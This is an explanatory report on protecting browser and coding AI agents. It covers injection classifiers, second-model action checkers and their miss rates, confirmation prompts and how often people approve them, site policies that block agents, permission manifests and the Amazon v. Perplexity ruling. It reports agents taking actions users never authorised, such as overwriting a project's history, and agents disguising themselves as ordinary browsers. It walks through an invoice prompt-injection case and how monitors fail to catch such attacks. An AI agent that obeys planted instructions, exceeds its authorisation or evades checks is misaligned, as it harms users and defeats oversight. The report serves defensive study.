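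Some 2026 classifiers look for planted instructions instead of predicting consequences. *WebAgentGuard* (2026) describes one that runs while the agent chooses its next action. It takes 2.15 or 3.24 seconds, depending on its size, and the agents tested took at least 5.43 seconds, so it adds little delay. Agents completed slightly fewer tasks when it was running, and the drop was largest in shopping, where tasks have more steps. In *WARD*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report almost perfect detection on unfamiliar benchmarks with few false alarms, much better than the detectors that Wang and colleagues tested. Neither classifier is designed to catch an agent's own mistakes, such as misreading a price.

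### A second model that checks each action

Parker describes Chrome's User Alignment Critic, a second Gemini model that checks whether each action the main model proposes serves the user's goal. If an action doesn't, the critic rejects it and gives feedback so that the main model can propose another. After repeated rejections, the agent can return control to the user. The critic receives only metadata about the action. Like the gating function that decides which sites Chrome's agent may use, it isn't exposed to unfiltered web content. Parker doesn't give the critic's error rates.

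Anthropic has published error rates for a similar check in Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve a bad action, or the tools' output, which might contain planted instructions. The check has two stages. In the first, the model makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons about the same information more carefully in the second stage and decides again.

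| Test actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions beyond what the user had authorised | Actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Attempts missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17% is imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated the user's request as consent. For example, it might count a request to clean up a proposed code change ("clean up the PR") as permission to overwrite the project's history.

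The semantic gap makes this design harder to use in a browser. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, the browser extension's automatic check has access to the latest screenshot. That should help it identify the button, but it also exposes the check to text written by strangers on the page. Chrome's critic avoids this exposure but has less information about what the click will do.

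Published success rates for attacks have fallen a long way. In a 2025 test with 123 scenarios, attacks on Anthropic's first browser extension succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards, according to eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot*. Anthropic now reports a rate below 0.08% for Claude Opus 4.8 with its current safeguards, though on a different set of attacks.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) includes a test by an outside company, Trajectory Labs, with 72 injection scenarios and ten attempts at each. Some of the tasks involved operating a browser. No attack succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 with the automatic check, but this is weak evidence for the check because the average success rate without it was only 0.09%. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol are better evidence that a second check helps, since the attack success rate fell from 19.03%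 to 5.83% with OpenAI's own automatic review. Anthropic commissioned the test, though, and it didn't include the safeguards built into either company's browser extension.

BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a less favourable result second-hand, from a test of auto mode with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The system missed 81% of the risky actions and blocked 19.8% of the harmless ones. The 128 scenarios varied how specific the user's request was, so many of them probably tested the kind of unclear consent that Anthropic also found difficult. Error rates on one set of tasks may therefore be a poor guide to error rates on another.

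### What the products ask about

Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* describes three modes. In the newer side panel's manual mode, the user approves each action or allows all actions on a website. The panel's default is the automatic mode, in which a classifier checks each action. In the third mode, the agent acts without user approval or automatic review. Anthropic also blocks adult sites and known piracy sites, and Claude asks before it opens a financial site.

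Like OpenAI's Chrome extension, ChatGPT's cloud browser asks before it uses a new website, but the user can let a model review the address instead, or allow every site (OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*). Permission to use a site doesn't cover consequential actions, so ChatGPT asks in the chat before it confirms a booking or makes a payment. Before it shares sensitive information, it has to explain what it will send, where and why. OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app* adds that text on a website can't authorise consequential actions.

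Chrome's auto browse asks the user before it opens banking or medical sites on a fixed list. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, it has the user take over the browser for some steps, including finalising financial transactions and accepting terms of service, rather than just approve them.

| Action | Claude in Chrome | ChatGPT's cloud browser | Chrome's auto browse |
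|---|---|---|---|
| Making a purchase | Prohibited | Asks first | User takes over |
| Creating an account | Prohibited | Asks first | User takes over |
| Deleting data permanently | Prohibited | Asks first | Asks first |
| Sending a message | Depends on the mode | Asks first | Asks first |

So none of these agents is supposed to buy the coffee maker unattended, even if it costs $42. This protects the user at a shop nobody has mapped, but defeats the purpose of the $50 condition.

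The table describes the companies' rules, which the software may not always follow. Google warns that auto browse might complete a purchase without permission. Anthropic's documents are inconsistent about entering sensitive data. The safety guide prohibits it, while the permissions guide allows it with the user's approval.

Some earlier OpenAI products relied more on supervision. The agent in Atlas paused on certain sensitive sites, such as banks, to check that the user was watching (OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT Agent on Atlas*). OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* describes a similar "watch mode" in a product that is no longer available. Atlas's closing date is 9 August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*). The cloud browser can keep working after the user closes the computer, so its protection depends more on asking the user at the right moments.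 Google still calls monitoring the most important protection for users of auto browse.

### How people answer prompts

A confirmation prompt helps only if the user reads it and understands what will happen. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a request to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic was arguing for fewer prompts, so it had an interest in this result. The testers may also have been less careful in a test environment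 than they would be with their own files, but that alone doesn't easily explain why they became less careful as a session went on.

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual actions. They may dislike a plan for reasons unrelated to safety, but the difference suggests that people pay more attention to one substantial question, like ceLLMate's confirmation screen, than to dozens of small ones.

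*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. A browser prompt for permission to click at a certain position would also leave the effect unclear.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tests whether better prompts lead to better decisions. In one example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. A planted instruction makes the agent copy the raw invoices into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the request doesn't reveal the problem.

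The researchers divided 80 volunteers among four kinds of prompt. Each person decided on six harmless and six unsafe requests.

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Details, the user's rule and a full history | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
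| The same facts, with the combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

More information clearly helped, but decisions took about twice as long. It is less certain that stating the combined effect helped more than providing the same facts in a log. The adjusted difference was a reduction of 7.9 percentage points in unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase.

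Even with the best prompt, participants let about a quarter of the unsafe requests through. Real users may do worse, because half the requests in this study were unsafe and the participants' only task was to review them. Someone who has seen hundreds of harmless prompts has much less reason to look closely at the next one.

### The arithmetic of interruptions

Suppose an agent takes *n* harmless actions and the checker wrongly flags each with probability *f*. If every false alarm produces a prompt, the user sees an average of *n* · *f* needless prompts. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is

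1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

In a task with 30 actions and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the user gets 1.5 needless prompts on average and has a 79% chance of getting at least one. The next table also uses the two rates from Claude Code, although they come from coding and may not hold in a browser.

| False-alarm rate | Average needless prompts in 30 actions | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5% | 2.55 | 93% |
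| 5% | 1.5 | 79% |
| 0.4% | 0.12 | 11% |

To keep that chance below 10%, the false-alarm rate would have to be under about 0.35%. The user would also get any prompts the task needs, such as one before the order.

The checker's errors in a real browser are unlikely to be independent, because a page that causes one error may cause more. This changes the chance that a task is interrupted, but not the average number of prompts per task. In an extreme case, the checker might flag all 30 actions in 5% of tasks and none in the rest. The average would still be 1.5 prompts, but 95% of tasks would run without any. *WebAgentGuard* tests a setting that lets the user approve a flagged page once, which helps with these repeated errors.

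When attacks are rare, false alarms outnumber real warnings by even more. Suppose one task in 1,000 includes a harmful action and the checker flags 90% of these harmful actions. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the user would see about 1,700 needless prompts for each one that warned of real harm.

After the checker flags a harmful action, the user still has to refuse it. If the checker flags the action with probability *r* and the user then refuses it with probability *h*, together they stop it with probability *r* · *h*. With *r* at 90%, that is about 41% at the 45% refusal rate for Hossain and colleagues' simplest prompt, and about 12% at the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's test. Blocking flagged actions without asking would stop the full 90%, but each false alarm would then block a harmless action. Claude Code's automatic mode usually blocks first and lets the agent try another approach. It returns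 to manual approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

A checker may prompt the user less often because it has become better at telling harmful actions from harmless ones, or only because it now lets more of both through. Claude Code's second stage, for example, cut false alarms but missed more of the unauthorised actions. Fewer prompts are therefore an improvement only if the checker doesn't miss more harmful actions. Counting completion within *k* approvals has the same limitation.

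### Model judgement and fixed limits

A model's main advantage is that it can assess an action on a site nobody has mapped. It can also apply a request that no existing rule covers. A $50 limit would permit the $42 coffee maker with the $6 warranty, but a checking model could detect that the user never asked for a warranty. Even some limits that browser code enforces, such as Agent Origin Sets, use a model to determine which sites a task needs.

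Models cannot yet reliably judge whether an agent has followed a policy. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compared several automatic evaluators with human labels on customer-service tasks. Their weighted agreement with people on policy compliance ranged from 0.595 to 0.672, while an evaluator that always answered "compliant" would have scored 0.688. Raw agreement among the people themselves was between 0.65 and 0.74. The study recommends turning each clause of a policy into a condition that code can check against individual events.

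A model that sees only the next action can also miss harm that builds up over several steps, as in the invoice example. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which data went into each file. It detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and using it to block actions cut one agent's rate of unsafe effects from 43.3% to 5.0%. A web agent would need a similar record of what it read and where it typed it, much like the labels in SPIDES. LEASH's checks before and after each step can catch a failed click, but not a successful click that the user didn't want.

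A checking model may also make the same error as the agent, especially if both are versions of the same model and see the same page. If a misleading layout makes the agent mistake the price before delivery for the total, the checker could easily do the same. ceLLMate's price rule would still block an $80 order at a shop with an accurate sitemap, even if both models misread the total. At a shop without a sitemap but with a stored card, the order would go through unless the user noticed the total on the confirmation prompt.

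## What websites permit and how they enforce it

A web agent that is able to buy a coffee maker and has the user's approval can still fail because the shop blocks it. In autumn 2026 several large companies refused agents access to some or all of their services.

Refusals reduce an agent's generality, and a benchmark score won't show this if every site in the benchmark lets the agent in. Suppose an agent completes a share *p* of tasks when no site refuses it, a share *a* of sites admit it, and a task needs *m* particular sites that decide independently. The task completion rate is then

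*p* · *a*ᵐ.

With invented values of 97% for *p* and 80% for *a*, the agent would complete 78% of the tasks that need one site and 50% of those that need three.

### Who refused agents, and why

The Verge, a technology news site, reported on the refusals on 17 October. The report covered two banks and brokers, Yelp and the airline Delta, according to *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)* (Neely, 2026). *亞馬遜、Yelp聯手金融航空業 築牆封殺AI購物助手* (何, 2026) gives more of the companies' reasons and also covers Amazon.

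| Company | What it refuses | Reason or condition | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Orders by Meta's assistant Muse and, reportedly, xAI's Grok Bot | Muse didn't identify itself as an AI and had no authorisation to enter accounts | None reported |
| JPMorgan Chase | Unauthorised agents in customers' accounts | Security | Read-only data through services such as Plaid |
| Charles Schwab | Unauthorised agents in customers' accounts | Security | The same read-only data, and Schwab's own assistant |
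| Yelp | Agents that don't pay for its data | A paid licence | Access under a licence |
| Delta | Bookings by other companies' agents | It has no partner that offers this | None yet, though Delta is evaluating the technology |

Financial companies have the strongest security argument. JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, said in October that some agents use shared login details and read the screen to transfer money, according to InternetUA's *Обмеження та заборони. Сайти блокують ШІ-агентів через ризики для безпеки та бізнесу* (2026). He called these methods unsafe and warned that customers who share their login details may be liable for what the agent does. Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, says that every week the company stops dozens of attempts by AI assistants to move customers' money. That figure doesn't show how many of those transfers customers had requested.

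Read-only access itself restricts an agent's autonomy. An agent that gets a balance through Plaid, a company that connects bank accounts to other software, can't use that connection to make a transfer, even if it tries to follow a planted instruction to make one. This limit doesn't depend on the agent recognising the "Transfer" button.

Yelp's motive is commercial. It has licensed its data to OpenAI, Perplexity and others, and 何 puts the expected income at tens of millions of dollars a year. Neely thinks Yelp wants payment for access rather than objecting to it on principle, and that businesses in general don't want an intermediary that keeps the customer's data and takes a share of the profit. eBay's rules also forbid unauthorised agents that buy for users. Booking Holdings, which owns several travel sites, says it declines to work with agents for practical reasons, including the difficulty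 of checking a traveller's identity and of cancelling several linked orders.

Amazon may have both kinds of motive. It cites unauthorised access to customers' accounts, but it also has its own AI shopping tools, including Buy for Me, which buys other brands' products on those brands' websites. Perplexity, which makes the Comet browser, has told a court that Amazon wants to stifle competition and "bombard" users with advertisements (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*).

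Other agents run into systems that companies built to stop scrapers and fraud. Muse met such checks on Walmart's website, even though Walmart is one of Meta's partners. InternetUA reports that the checks weren't designed to block Muse. Users have also described new blocks at Cars.com and Amtrak, but a user who sees only an error page can't tell whether the company meant to block the agent. It is also unclear whether Delta blocks agents. The Verge reported that Delta was stopping them from booking, but the statement that 何 cites shows only that Delta hasn't authorised anyone to offer booking through agents.

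A reliable way to recognise agents could solve the problem when a site blocks them by accident, but it makes a deliberate block more effective.

### How agents identify themselves

A browser sends every site a user-agent string, a line of text giving the browser's name and version. An agent's developer can put the agent's name in this string, but any program can send any string, so a scraper can identify itself as Chrome. An agent running in the user's own browser is especially hard to recognise because its requests carry the user's cookies and normally look like the user's own.

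Web Bot Auth makes it much harder to impersonate a bot. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes it as a way for a bot to identify itself cryptographically to any site. The bot signs its requests with a private key, and the site checks the signature with the matching public key. A scraper that copies the bot's name but lacks the key fails the check.

An agent can also show that it acts for a real customer without identifying them. Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify have announced Private Access Control Tokens (PACT) for this purpose. A site where a person already has a record, such as past purchases, issues a token, and the agent presents it to another site as evidence that somebody vouches for the visitor. This could spare the agent some of the checks meant for scrapers.

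Neither method shows whether the user wanted a particular purchase, and neither limits what the agent does after the site lets it in. A prompt injection can misdirect a correctly identified agent as easily as an anonymous one.

Developers also have mixed incentives to use these methods. Identifying an agent makes access easier on sites that welcome it but helps other sites enforce a ban. Amazon complained that both Muse and Comet's agent failed to identify themselves.

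### agent-permissions.json

A site that can only admit or refuse an agent cannot allow it to do some things and not others. *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (Marro, Chan and colleagues, January 2026) proposes a file called agent-permissions.json, in which site owners can give more specific permissions. A travel site could let agents check seats but require a person's approval before an agent pays. The file is modeled on robots.txt, which site owners have used since 1994 to list the pages that crawlers, such as those of search engines, should not visit.

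The agent looks for the file at a fixed address on the site. A page can also link to its own file, which replaces the general one for that page. The file must contain a set of rules for page elements and basic information, such as its version and the date of its last update. It may also include guidelines in ordinary language and a list of interfaces the site prefers agents to use.

Each element rule combines an action with a CSS selector and either allows or forbids it. Allowed actions can carry further conditions. Marro and colleagues give these examples:

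| Action | Selector | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| `click_element` | `.no-agent` | Forbidden |
| `follow_link` | `*` (any link) | Allowed if a person confirms |
| `click_element` | `#post` | Allowed up to 10 times in 3,600 seconds |

A site owner can also restrict an action to certain hours or limit how many actions run at once. With separate rules for reading, clicking and submitting, the owner can show an agent a form without letting it send anything.

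Ordinary code can enforce these rules on the agent's side. When the model proposes a click, the software that drives the browser checks the rules and blocks the click if one forbids it. This check doesn't depend on the model's judgement, so a malicious review can't bypass a rule by manipulating the model.

The guidelines cover behaviour that selectors can't express. One example requires an agent that creates an account to add "_bot" to the username. Another forbids agents from sending direct messages to users other than the site's administrators. The agent's software puts these guidelines into the prompt, and Marro and colleagues accept that this can't guarantee compliance. Levy and colleagues' agents, for example, often broke policies in their prompts. A malicious site could also write a prompt injection as a guideline, so developers have to treat the file as untrusted.

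The proposal leaves enforcement to others by design, for three reasons. Many small sites couldn't afford the infrastructure, a format that covers only permissions is easier to keep simple and stable, and methods of detecting and slowing down bots can improve without any change to the file. A site that runs a firewall could check whether a visitor follows the published rules instead of whether it is automated.

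An agent can ignore the file in which a site publishes its permissions, but Marro and colleagues expect many developers to comply because compliant agents should meet fewer blocks and CAPTCHAs. The history of robots.txt only partly supports this expectation. The major search engines have mostly respected it, but scrapers, which are built to collect as much data as possible, often don't. Sites funded by advertising have less reason to publish permissions, since even a compliant agent may cost them income.

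A site needs some enforcement of its own. For example, if the rate limit is ten posts an hour and each agent counts only its own posts, a thousand users' agents could post 10,000 times in an hour without any of them breaking the limit, and only the site can measure that total.

The file takes less work than ceLLMate's agent sitemaps because nobody has to map the site's requests. Marro and colleagues also built a tool that crawls the site and turns policies in ordinary language, such as a ban on links containing the word "buy", into selectors. But a selector can stop matching after a redesign, as with AC4A's files, leaving a forbidden button without a rule. The paper presents its tools as a demonstration and gives no figures for how often agents comply or how many tasks they still complete.

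These rules also serve the site's interests, which only sometimes match the user's. A shop might require a person to confirm an order, which would protect a user whose agent had picked the wrong coffee maker. But the shop has no obvious reason to stop agents from accepting its $6 warranty. The conditions in the proposal don't include amounts of money, so separate software would still have to enforce the user's $50 limit.

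### Functions that a page offers

A site can also let agents call functions directly instead of clicking buttons. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard by which agents discover and call functions in other software, and WebMCP applies the same idea to web pages. web.dev's *Build agent-friendly websites* recommends that developers use WebMCP to define explicit tasks and actions, which compatible agents can call.

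Such functions could remove several causes of failure. An agent that calls a search function with a maximum price doesn't need to find and drag a slider. A function that sets data sharing to "off" has the same result whatever the current setting is, whereas clicking a toggle turns sharing on if it was already off. Developers can also redesign the page without changing the function's name or inputs, so the agent doesn't need to relearn the site.

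Developers can also make ordinary pages easier for agents to use without providing functions. web.dev advises keeping controls such as "Add to cart" in the same place across pages. It also advises making any control that a task needs larger than 8 square pixels, because a model may otherwise filter it out.

Named functions would also make agents easier to restrict, because a browser could withhold the function that places an order. If the order function receives the final total as an input, code could refuse any call above $50. The site operator would supply the knowledge that Baya's developers had to build into their interfaces by hand.

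This works only if the browser also controls the agent's clicks. Otherwise, an agent that isn't allowed to call the order function could press the order button instead. Blocking all clicks on sites that provide functions would prevent this, but the agent would then fail at any task the site's developers hadn't written a function for.

The user also has to trust the function, since a shop could write one that adds the shop's warranty by default. Many shops' pages run scripts from outside companies with the shop's origin, so a browser would need to check who supplied each function before relying on it. The agent also reads the function's description, so a dishonest site could plant instructions there too.

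### The Personal Agent Protocol

In October 2026 a group of companies proposed that agents and businesses settle access by agreement. Meta and Sierra, which sells customer-service agents to companies, are developing the Personal Agent Protocol with Genesys, Instinct, Rocket, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). Sierra (2026) announced the project on 6 October. Later that month it published a draft, nicknamed Poppy, and named 35 more design partners.

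*Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* (Neely, 2026) describes a protocol for how an agent finds a company, starts a session for a customer and signs in. The session uses OAuth, an established standard that lets a person give software limited access to an account without sharing the password. The customer chooses read-only or write access. The company decides what the agent can do and whether it works through the website, a programming interface or the company's own agent.

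With this arrangement, a company can give an agent's session fewer powers than the customer's own and enforce the limits on its servers. If a planted instruction led the agent to attempt a purchase in a read-only session, the shop would refuse the request.

However, two levels of access are too coarse for buying the coffee maker. The agent needs write access to order it, but write access alone doesn't cap spending at $50 or limit the agent to one purchase. Sierra has suggested that more detailed permissions and payment extensions could follow. Neely expects most customers to accept the defaults the software recommends, which would give whoever sets them a great deal of influence. It is also unclear who pays for the agent's mistakes.

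Such an agreement covers only the companies that join. Amazon wasn't among the companies named at the launch, and a regional shop may never hear of the protocol. Competing standards could divide the web further. PYMNTS's *AI Competitors Team to Prevent Agentic Fragmentation* (2026) reports that rival AI companies are working together on protocols to let different agents communicate.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

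Amazon's dispute with Perplexity is the main test so far of whether a site can use the law to keep out an agent sent by a customer. The assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser can log in to a customer's Amazon account, search for products and buy them. Amazon says, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, that the companies agreed to pause such shopping in 2024, and that Perplexity later resumed it and disguised its agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. In November 2025, Amazon demanded that Perplexity stop, then sued.

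Amazon relied on two laws against hacking, the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) and a similar Californian statute. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon had to show under the federal law that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation or by exceeding it, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

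On 9 March 2026 the trial judge, Maxine Chesney, granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case continues. She found strong evidence that Comet enters accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", according to Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser*. She ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's systems and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. Perplexity appealed. Law360's *Court Stays Perplexity AI Agent Injunction After 9th Circuit Order* (2026) reports that a court had suspended the injunction by 2 April.

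At the appeal hearing, Judge Eric Tung suggested viewing the case as one in which the user gives Perplexity a key and Perplexity then enters Amazon's computers. Stockopedia quotes him as saying that much of the case "turns on the proper analogy". Another judge, John Hinderaker, said that a law from 1986 wasn't really written with AI in mind.

On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit appeal court rejected the key analogy and cancelled the injunction. The judges held that the user was the one who accessed Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The Assistant takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The user's computer then communicates with Amazon. The judges described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes".

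This reasoning may not protect every web agent. In an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, the company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook without first passing through a user's computer. Cooley warns that agents carry more legal risk when they don't use the customer's computer as a relay. That could include agents in cloud browsers, which connect to shops from the provider's servers. Cloud browsers are safer for users because they keep the agent away from their other accounts, but they could increase the developer's legal risk.

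The judges assessed only whether Amazon was likely to win under the two hacking laws, and they left open claims based on contract or other wrongs. They found Amazon's cybersecurity concerns unconvincing and its evidence of harm weak, but they were judging only the evidence so far.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit on 18 August to reconsider the August ruling, according to EcomCrew's *Perplexity Just Won the Appeal Amazon's Court Order Was Waiting On*. The court rejected Amazon's latest request on 10 September, leaving the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). The case has returned to the trial court, and the main dispute was still unresolved in early November.

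### Whether the user's permission is enough

Perplexity argues that its agent does nothing on Amazon that a person with a browser couldn't do. EFF, a digital-rights group that submitted a brief to the appeal court, agrees that users, not Perplexity, access Amazon's servers. The argument might continue that if people may shop with a screen reader or a password manager, Amazon shouldn't get to choose their other tools. The judges also worried that Amazon's reading of the CFAA could expose ordinary users to criminal liability for using an agent. If every site had to agree beforehand, general agents would work only where somebody had already negotiated access.

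Amazon argues that the ruling takes away a site owner's control over which agents may enter. The owner also bears some of the consequences when an agent goes wrong, such as a returned order or a disputed transfer, despite not having chosen the agent and being unable to inspect it. The banks' objections are strongest here, because a customer may honestly approve an agent without understanding that a planted instruction could send the money elsewhere.

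McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling as better precedent than the injunction it replaced. In comments added to McCarthy's post, law professor Eric Goldman argues that site owners need legal power against hostile attacks but will claim more of it than they need. He adds that if courts enforced every restriction in a site's terms, people would have to check that they had permission before visiting any website.

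Under the August ruling, a customer's permission can keep an agent like Perplexity's outside the hacking laws, but the ruling doesn't require Amazon to serve the agent. A footnote lets Amazon still regulate access through its terms of service with users, and Amazon blocked Muse in September. Goldman raises the possibility that Amazon could bring claims against the customers themselves if Perplexity isn't responsible for the access.

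The limits a user sets on an agent can't remove the risk that it will break a website's terms. An agent told to buy a particular coffee maker for less than $50 may do exactly that and still violate the shop's terms. The agent could check for an agent-permissions.json file before it logs in, but on most sites it would presumably have to interpret the terms of service instead.
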